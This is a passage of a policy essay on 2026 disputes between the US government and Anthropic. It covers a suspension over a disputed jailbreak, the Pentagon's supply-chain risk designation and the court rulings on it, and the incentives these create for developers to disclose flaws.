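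The government said the technology was essential to national security. It also disagreed with Anthropic about the seriousness of a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. If officials were right about the jailbreak, a short suspension would have been a small sacrifice to keep a powerful hacking tool from foreign attackers. Anthropic had also just launched an expensive product, which gave it a strong commercial reason to consider its safeguards good enough, so the government shouldn't simply have taken its word.

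However, nationality was a poor way to limit the danger, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and a British hospital or one of Anthropic's foreign security engineers lost access to a tool that might have helped. RUSI argues that the episode showed allies they could lose a frontier model overnight, and that this will push them towards building their own models or using open Chinese ones. The government relaxed the order within weeks, according to The Record. Anthropic and the White House also began working on a shared way to judge how severe a model's flaws are, though it would have been better to agree on one before the launch.

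The dispute with the Pentagon has lasted longer. It began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in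 mid-November.

The government's best argument is that a commander can't depend on a model whose developer might change its behaviour or withdraw it during an operation, and that elected officials, rather than a company, should decide how the armed forces fight within the law. Anthropic can reply that any supplier may set terms, and that a customer who dislikes them can buy from someone else. A designation goes much further than refusing a contract, because it labels the company a danger to others. Both arguments have some force. Courts have reached different results in two cases under different laws.

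The Pentagon supports Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses Mythos to search for flaws, while treating the developer of Mythos as a supply-chain risk. These policies also look awkward together, but they can be reconciled because a bad result from scanning public code does much less harm than a model that fails in combat. Still, a developer might conclude that cooperating with one part of the government earns it little goodwill from another.

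RUSI worries that each company has to negotiate its own terms, and that a company already labelled a risk has little power to refuse "voluntary" access. The June directive also gives developers a reason to be less candid about jailbreaks. Anthropic has continued to cooperate so far. It joined the August framework and reportedly told the NSA about its encryption research. A less exposed company, or one with less to gain from being a trusted partner, might have kept quiet.
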